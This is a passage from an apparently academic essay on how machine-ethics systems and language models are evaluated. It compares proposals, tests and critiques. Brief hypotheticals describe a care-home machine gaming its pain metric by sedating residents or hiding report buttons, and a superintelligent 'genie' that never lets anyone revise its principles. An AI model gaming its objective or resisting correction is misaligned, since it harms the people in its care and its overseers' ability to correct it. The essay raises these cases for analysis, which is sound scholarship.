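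The same reader noticed that the compromise between people depends on which outcomes the model treats as the same. A simple points system, which is not Ku's, shows how. Three people want their town to build a park and two want a library, and each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The park wins by 3 to 2. Now suppose the model treats a library with a red door and one with a blue door as different outcomes, and everybody slightly prefers red. The park gets 6 points, the red-doored library 7 and the blue-doored one 2, so the library wins only because the model counts the two door colours as separate outcomes. Ku replied that the first version assumes a correct list of what the world contains.

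Other gaps are moral, and one concerns Gips's question of who counts. Ku's function starts from adult human brains, so children and animals apparently count only as far as adults care about them. And if a bigot's own standards endorse his bigotry, the third step will preserve it, and only the compromise with everyone else can limit its effect. Even if these choices are reasonable, they are philosophical, so the claim to have left only engineering is too strong. Ku's description of the work as a scaffold, in which others could replace any component with a different theory, is easier to defend.

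### Does a case outside the scope count?

Muehlhauser and Helm mention McLaren, Guarini and Powers among the people whose approaches would be unsafe in a superoptimizer. They are surely right, but none of the three had proposed such a use, and Powers had not offered a system.

A narrow system can be defended on the ground that it was not built for the cases in which it would fail, just as a lift rated for eight people is not faulty because it would fail with eighty. MedEthEx, for example, covers one dilemma in one kind of conversation. A critic who objects that a proposal would lead to catastrophe must also show that it was meant for a machine that could cause one. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton are fairer on this point in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*. They observe that machine ethics usually assumes machines less autonomous than people and embedded in human society, and say that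 these assumptions suit the near future well, even if they do not hold in every case.

I think the reply succeeds against the simple version of the objection. But a case outside the scope can still count against an author who has claimed more elsewhere, as the Andersons did about ethics in general. Calling a proposal a "first step" can also imply a larger claim. Müller quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared such talk in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Whether a first step is progress depends on the author's stated goal. MedEthEx is plausibly a step towards better advice in hospitals, but much less plausibly a step towards a safe superoptimizer.

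A case outside a proposal's intended scope can also expose a fault that matters within it. Suppose a critic adds a nuclear missile to the weapons of Arkin's governor and puts a single enemy truck in an empty desert. The governor checks the most effective weapon first, and no civilians are nearby, so it would use the missile. Arkin never meant it to control nuclear weapons, but checking weapons in that order also led it to choose a bomb that might kill the people in the taxi.

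### When a system leaves its scope

A better objection to partial specifications is that a limit on scope protects people only if the user or the machine enforces it. A doctor who uses MedEthEx can see that a patient has tuberculosis and that the program does not consider the risk to the neighbours. A robot that acts alone has to detect when its rules no longer fit the situation. Suppose delivery robots make a million trips a year and one trip in 10,000 leads to a situation their designers did not foresee. If the robots detect 90 of these 100 situations and stop, they will still apply the wrong rules in the other ten, and stopping may itself be dangerous in some of the 90.

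People may also mislead the robot about its situation. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that the danger of deceit is greatest when an operator orders a robot to do something unethical, which is when machine ethics is supposed to help. A nurse who wants a robot to give a fatal injection could tell it that the syringe contains salt water. As far as the robot can tell, it is doing a routine job within its scope.

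Susan and Michael Anderson reply to the worry about new situations in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). In their approach, a learned principle drives all of the machine's behaviour and ideally ensures that it is ethical even in situations nobody anticipated. They say they have observed this in their projects and that it is surely better than the human record. But an author who claims that a principle will handle unanticipated situations can't also defend it by saying that a new case is outside its scope. Critics may test the principle on such cases, and GenEth's driving rule failed in the case of a driver swerving to avoid a child.

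Limiting a machine to a suitable domain is more promising. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will have full moral competence, but thinks artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where moral sensitivity matters less. This supports building narrow systems, as long as each machine stays in its area. A machine may need the moral sensitivity it lacks to recognise that it has left that area, so a person should usually check for this.

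How much a mistake matters also depends on whether people can correct it. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) responds to the objection that Kantian ethics is wrong too often to be safe in a machine. It replies that any ethical theory has bugs, as does any other set of instructions, and that engineers should install safeguards against malfunction as they would in any machine. This is convincing for a robot that its owner can switch off and reprogram, but it doesn't answer Muehlhauser and Helm, whose genie never lets anyone revise its principles. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* also argues that an ethical machine would not reprogram itself to escape its ethics, because that would be unethical. This is true only if the machine's ethics is already correctly specified and part of its goals, and achieving that is the problem Muehlhauser and Helm started with.

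A system can leave its scope even if it stays in the same place. A care home might tell a machine to keep the pain its residents report as low as possible. At first the machine can only adjust beds and remind nurses about painkillers, which it does well. If the home then lets it set doses and manage the buttons residents press to report pain, it can reduce reported pain by sedating everyone or making the buttons harder to reach. The rule, the residents and the job are the same, but the machine can do more. Muehlhauser and Helm quote Moor's advice that "more powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics", and this applies even to machines far less powerful than a superoptimizer, such as the one in the care home.

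## Which standard of evaluation fits which claim

The care-home machine needed better ethics as it became able to do more. How strictly to test a proposal also depends on what its author claims for it. The table compares the main proposals but leaves out Thomas Powers's Kantian machine, which he did not build.

| Proposal | Status claimed | Scope | Source of the moral content | Test | What the test showed |
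|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Research program that gives no verdicts | Pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth | Reasons that people encoded by hand | Five ethicists graded its texts | Mostly reasonable comparisons, but worse than the human ones |
| SIROCCO | Research program that supplies information | Engineering ethics | Opinions of an engineering society's review board | Predicting what the board cited | The board's links between principles and facts improve the predictions |
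| MedEthEx | "First step", and evidence that machines can learn to make ethical decisions | One dilemma, eighteen combinations of scores | Ethicists' answers to four cases | The other fourteen cases | All correct, but only one question required extrapolation |
| GenEth | Tool for developing principles, with "verified" results | Dilemmas that an ethicist enters, four of them in the test | An ethicist's answers | 28 questions to five ethicists | 88% agreement, with a serious fault in the driving rule undetected |
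| Moral Case Classifier | Test of a philosophical thesis | Killing and letting die | Guarini's labels | New cases and an analysis of the hidden units | It generalises, apparently by giving each feature a constant direction |
| Deontic logic for hospital robots | General method with an example | Any code that people can formalise | A code that people choose | Machine-checked proof | One of four codes guarantees the best outcome, if the robots obey it |
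| Double effect in prospective logic | Preliminary attempt | Six trolley problems | A doctrine, with intentions labelled by hand | Comparison with most people's judgments | Six matches, but the programmers knew the verdicts in advance |
| Arkin's governor | "Very preliminary" research | Lethal force by military robots | Laws of war, rules of engagement and invented limits on damage | Simulated scenarios | The rules work if the robot's information is true |
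| Winfield's consequence engine | Proof of principle | People near a hole | The designers' ranking of harms | Robot trials, and model checking of a rewritten version | It always saved one proxy human, but lost both of two in 14 of 33 runs |
| Delphi | Research prototype, on a website that gave verdicts | Everyday situations, though the website accepted any question | Crowdworkers' judgments | Ratings of 1,000 held-out answers | Crowdworkers found 92.8% plausible |
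| MetaEthical.AI | Initial prototype of a full specification | Every decision of a superintelligent machine | People's own standards, extrapolated | Automated tests of about 42% of the procedures | Nothing yet about what it would recommend |

In most rows, the test relies on the same source as the moral content. SIROCCO learned from the board and was tested on how well it predicted the board, while Delphi was both trained and judged by crowdworkers. Zhong and colleagues found this tendency across the field. Such a test can show that a system has captured its source, but not that the source is wrong. Delphi's developers made an exception when they compared its answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the crowdworkers had no part in writing.

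### Eight criteria and four kinds of claim

A criterion is decisive for a claim if failing it would defeat the claim. It is helpful if the result counts for or against the claim without settling it, and beside the point if the claim could be true whatever the result.

| Criterion | Illustration | Proof of concept | Usable tool | Complete solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts or the public | Beside the point | Decisive if the claim is to capture their judgments | Helpful | Helpful |
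| Held-out performance | Decisive if the idea concerns learning | Decisive if the system learns | Decisive | Decisive |
| Consistency | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Decisive |
| Quality of reasons | Decisive | Helpful | Decisive for an adviser | Helpful |
| Verification | Beside the point | Decisive if the claim is a guarantee | Decisive if a rare error could be grave | Decisive |
| Speed | Beside the point | Beside the point | Decisive if the machine must act in time | Decisive if the solution must run |
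| Behaviour outside the scope | Beside the point | Beside the point | Decisive if the machine can leave its scope unnoticed | Does not arise |
| Usefulness | Beside the point | Beside the point | Decisive | Helpful |

Agreement is the most popular criterion, but people often expect it to show more than it can. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes three standards that testers use. None is reliable, because the public can be wrong, ethicists can be divided, and the law doesn't forbid most lies. These problems hardly affect the claim that a method can capture somebody's judgments, since that person's judgments are then the right standard even if they are mistaken. The problems are much more serious for a tool that gives advice, because it may be right when it disagrees with most people.

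Agreement also depends on who people think they are agreeing with. *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind publication, reports experiments in which people read justifications for choices and were less likely to agree with those they believed an AI had written, whoever had written them. Hiding the source doesn't fully solve this, because readers guess it. Clues such as length and typing errors influenced their guesses, which were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. A low agreement score may therefore partly reflect what people think of machines.

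How good a held-out score must be depends on the claim. GenEth matched the project's ethicist on all eleven held-out questions, which is a good result for a proof of concept. But even if the questions were a random sample of the cases a tool would meet, eleven successes would be statistically compatible with a true error rate of almost 24%, and no number of successes could establish that the tool was a complete solution.

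Consistency is easier to test, because nobody has to know the right answer. If a rule ranks one action above another and also the reverse, as GenEth's driving rule does when a driver swerves to avoid a child, it hasn't settled the case and can't be a complete solution. In a prototype, such a fault is a reason to revise the rule. But a consistent program can still be wrong, as one that always told the school counsellor to stay silent would be in the case of the diabetic girl.

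The quality of a program's reasons is decisive even for a toy model, because the model has to implement the idea it illustrates. A tool may not need good reasons. A robot that stops people from falling into holes is useful even if it can't explain itself. But a program that advises doctors needs to give its reasons, because without them a doctor can't tell when to ignore the advice.

Engineers can usually take their time over verification. Nallur reports that it took four days to verify four properties of the system that Dennis, Fisher and others designed for unmanned aircraft. That is acceptable if the engineers finish before take-off. But Nallur adds that an aircraft's situation and permitted policies may change during a flight, and model checkers could not deal with such changes in real time. The system's decisions must also be fast enough. A robot that has half a second to prevent a fall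 fails as a tool if it takes two seconds to decide, but it could still show that the method works.

Usefulness matters most to the people who would buy or rely on a machine, and researchers have tested it least. Nallur notes that nobody tried MedEthEx with users in a real setting. Only 27% of the machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed process their input automatically, and about one in five has a user interface. Those figures are reasonable for prototypes, but a busy nurse could not use most of these systems.

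A test of usefulness also has to cover the combined effect of a system's many decisions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, give the example of an algorithm that allocates donated kidneys and favours patients in better general health. Suppose 20 of every 100 richer patients and 50 of every 100 poorer ones have a second illness. If the algorithm passes over everyone with a second illness, 80 of the richer patients remain eligible but only 50 of the poorer ones. An ethicist who compared two patients at a time might approve every choice without noticing this difference. Awad and colleagues therefore propose a cycle in which researchers formalise a principle, study its effects and revise it.

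### What the surveys found

Tolmeijer and colleagues classified 49 papers, which describe 48 machines. Over half had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as an example scenario or a remark that the results looked reasonable. The others split about evenly between tests and formal proofs. Tolmeijer and colleagues classed the evaluation of Arkin's governor as informal because his group relied on example scenarios. They correctly counted both MedEthEx and Guarini's network as tested, but accuracy was MedEthEx's main result and only a minimum requirement for Guarini.

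The survey accepts that an informal evaluation may be enough when an author is mainly building a theory. It also argues that people exaggerate how hard evaluation is in practice. Philosophers may never agree about trolley problems, but people largely agree on how a carer should behave on an ordinary day, and a machine with limited powers will rarely face anything harder. This is a good reason to test machines on ordinary cases from the job they will do, so the survey asks experts in each field to assemble typical tasks with agreed answers.

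Nallur, also writing in 2020, found that researchers mostly tested their machines on dilemmas, most often the trolley problem. In another, called Cake or Death, a robot must choose between baking a cake and killing someone. It shows how a machine that can influence its own values may arrive at the obviously wrong answer. Nallur concedes that such dilemmas may represent only one kind of decision, but expects engineers to keep using them until somebody offers another objective test. They are objective only in that everyone can run the same case. If two robots treat the trolley problem differently, we can't determine from the dilemma which robot is better.

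To compare implementations more systematically, Nallur proposed seven axes:

- whether anyone evaluated the system with users
- whether anyone evaluated it in simulation
- how it represents actions
- how it represents ethical values
- whether it considers one agent or several
- whether it keeps learning
- whether other people can download it.

He applied the axes to ten implementations, and only three had user studies. The axes help an engineer choose a design but are a poor guide to how well anyone has tested it. None of them covers formal proof, so the aircraft system gets "no" for both users and simulation, even though its designers had verified it by model checking. The axes also omit what each author claimed, so a toy and a product with the same features would get the same entries.

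Five years later, Zhong and colleagues still found no standard metric. Many researchers devise their own criteria and test problems that often can't be compared. Nearly half of the top-down papers Zhong and colleagues examined had no evaluation, while most bottom-up papers had one. They suggest that many authors had not implemented their ideas fully enough to test them. The figure also reflects their strict definition of evaluation, which excludes talking the reader through an example. Tolmeijer and colleagues would call that an informal evaluation.

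The missing evaluations are a problem for only some of these papers. A paper that explains how one might formalise a doctrine needs a working example, and a survey of public opinion would add little. A paper that offers the same formalism to control a robot needs much more than that. Bottom-up researchers find testing easier because they already have labelled cases and can keep some back. Their better record of testing therefore doesn't show that their systems are better.

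Zhong and colleagues also say that many of the challenges McLaren described in 2006 persist. It would be fair to judge the field by its progress in connecting abstract rules with particular situations, but unfair to blame programmers for the lack of an agreed ethical theory, since philosophers have not agreed on one in more than two thousand years.

The survey calls for standard protocols and metrics, which would help people compare tools that do the same job, such as two robots that remind patients to take their medicine. A single metric for the whole field would be a mistake, because it would rank Guarini's network against Delphi even though they answer different questions.

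### Does anyone need moral machines?

Some critics think machine ethicists should justify the whole enterprise before anyone asks how well a particular system works. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject each of the usual reasons for building machines that reason morally. They ask for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study the subject.

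One reason given for building moral machines is that they are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work where lives are at stake without having a moral role. They describe Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and informs the operator, who makes the decision. Another reason is that moral reasoning would prevent harm. They answer that guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors make these machines safe without making them moral. They add that if a machine is too complex to predict, people can restrict where they use it.

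In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, machine ethicists and commentators agree only that research in the field is worthwhile, and they justify it in different ways. Susan and Michael Anderson consider it inevitable that machines will act independently in ways that matter morally, and they want people to keep control where the ethics is in dispute. Adam Poulsen defends moral reasoning in care robots, partly because there are too few carers, but sees no need for it in a surgical robot. Ben Byford points out that a driverless car often can't wait for a person to decide.

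Fabio Fossa makes the best reply to the example of Corti. If a task requires moral judgment when a person does it, delegating the whole task to a machine also delegates that judgment. A robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine must do something when she refuses. If it always reports her, or never does, its designers have made the moral decision for every patient in advance. That may be acceptable, but calling the robot merely safe hides the fact that they made a moral decision.

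One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples supports this point. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape from a violent partner, and her car won't start because it detects alcohol. They use the case to show how hard it is for a machine to prevent its own misuse. But the alcohol lock does this harm without any moral reasoning, and it is the kind of simple safety feature they recommend elsewhere.

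They are more convincing about the claim that machines would be better moral reasoners than people. Establishing that claim would require a standard of moral truth that doesn't depend on human judgment, and no proposal in the table has one. They add that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill to make them. They also object that words like "moral" encourage users to believe that a robot cares about them, which is a good reason for sellers to avoid such words.

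Their objection to the last reason, that building these machines improves our understanding of morality, is weaker. They say that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason, so implementing a theory teaches us little about human morality. But Gips also hoped to learn what the theories assume, and we can learn that without studying how people reason. Coding the cancer case for MedEthEx, for example, raised the question of whether a few lost months of life are a harm or a lost benefit.

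The two sides disagree less about policy than their exchange suggests. Alan Winfield treats the work as science. He asks whether anyone can model moral behaviour on a computer, and doubts that using such machines in the real world is wise. A ban on sales would not affect his experiments. The burden of proof should therefore depend on the claim. A researcher experimenting with two small robots and a virtual hole needs only an interesting question, but a company that sells a moral robot should have to show that customers need it, that it works, and that a simpler device wouldn't do.

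### The same questions about language models

The dispute is more urgent now that people ask language models for moral advice. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. The number of such papers had been doubling about every 14 months.

| Feature of the evaluation | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asks the model for verdicts | 68 |
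| Compares the verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Checks consistency | 28 |
| Assesses the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Uses some form of moral Turing test | 7 |
| Tests whether the model knows that it needs more information | 3 |

Almost all the papers gave models cases in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues say this is like doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. Truth-Teller had the same problem, but it matters more for a chatbot, whose users may not know which facts to mention.

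Snoswell and colleagues also doubt that moral questions, apart from extreme cases, have a correct answer against which to mark a model. Reasonable people disagree, and combining their opinions can produce nonsense. Suppose that three crowdworkers rank three values:

- Ann puts honesty first, then loyalty, then fairness.
- Ben puts loyalty first, then fairness, then honesty.
- Cal puts fairness first, then honesty, then loyalty.

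Two of the three people rank honesty above loyalty, two rank loyalty above fairness, and two rank fairness above honesty. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

This creates a conflict between two popular criteria, accurate prediction of majority opinion and transitivity. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) proposes transitivity as a test of moral competence. Under this test, a model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above fairness should also rank honesty above fairness. A model that perfectly predicted the majority opinion of Ann, Ben and Cal would fail the test, so it would be a poor adviser even though it succeeded as a model of public opinion.

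Snoswell and colleagues want a model to behave like a reasonable person rather than match a reference answer. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. This standard suits an adviser much better than a score for matching crowdworkers, but somebody still has to decide where the acceptable range ends. Approval of genocide is clearly outside it, while people who disagree about euthanasia may also disagree about which views on it are reasonable.

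The reasons a model gives also need checking, but none of the 69 papers investigated whether those reasons had produced its verdict. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model might imitate moral reasoning without any stable basis for it, which they call the facsimile problem. They recommend both confirmatory tests and adversarial ones, which try to expose such imitation. In an adversarial test, for example, a tester could describe a trolley heading for five shop-window dummies and see whether the model still sacrifices a man to save them.

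According to UAB, the university of the co-author Joshua May, the paper argues that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This is plausible for a general chatbot because nobody can list the questions that millions of users will ask it, whereas anyone could check all eighteen of MedEthEx's cases. An evaluator therefore has to learn something about how the model reaches its answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes a dispute over whether "moral competence" fits these models at all, since on a strong reading it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A hospital testing a model as an adviser can leave that question open, because it needs to know whether the model responds to the right facts, and a model might do so without caring about anyone.

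Held-out cases are also harder to find for a language model, because its training data may include published tests. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then resembled people's ratings significantly less, though the size of the drop varied between models. If rewording can have this effect, a high score on the original scenarios is weak evidence of how a model will rate new ones.

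Some researchers now separately test the skills that can't be seen from a model's verdict alone. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, assess whether a model identifies the relevant features of a case, weighs them, connects them with reasons, reaches a coherent judgment and notices missing information. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that GPT-4o beat non-expert humans on four of the five skills with standard vignettes, but that several models did worse than the humans when the vignettes included irrelevant details.

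Both the models and the methods have changed since then. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added irrelevant material to cases and tested eight models. The added material changed how many features the models listed but not the moral content of their answers, and the paper draws an optimistic conclusion. The result is good evidence that the models are hard to distract, but weaker evidence that they notice what matters, because the method compares a model's answers with one another and has no human baseline. A model that overlooked a patient's fear in every version of a case would look as stable as one that always noticed it.

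*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of against a human baseline, before anyone decides which values a model should have. Such tests can eliminate models too incoherent to follow any set of values, but they can't distinguish coherent models that respect patients from those that despise them. A hospital would still have to judge the content of a model's advice.
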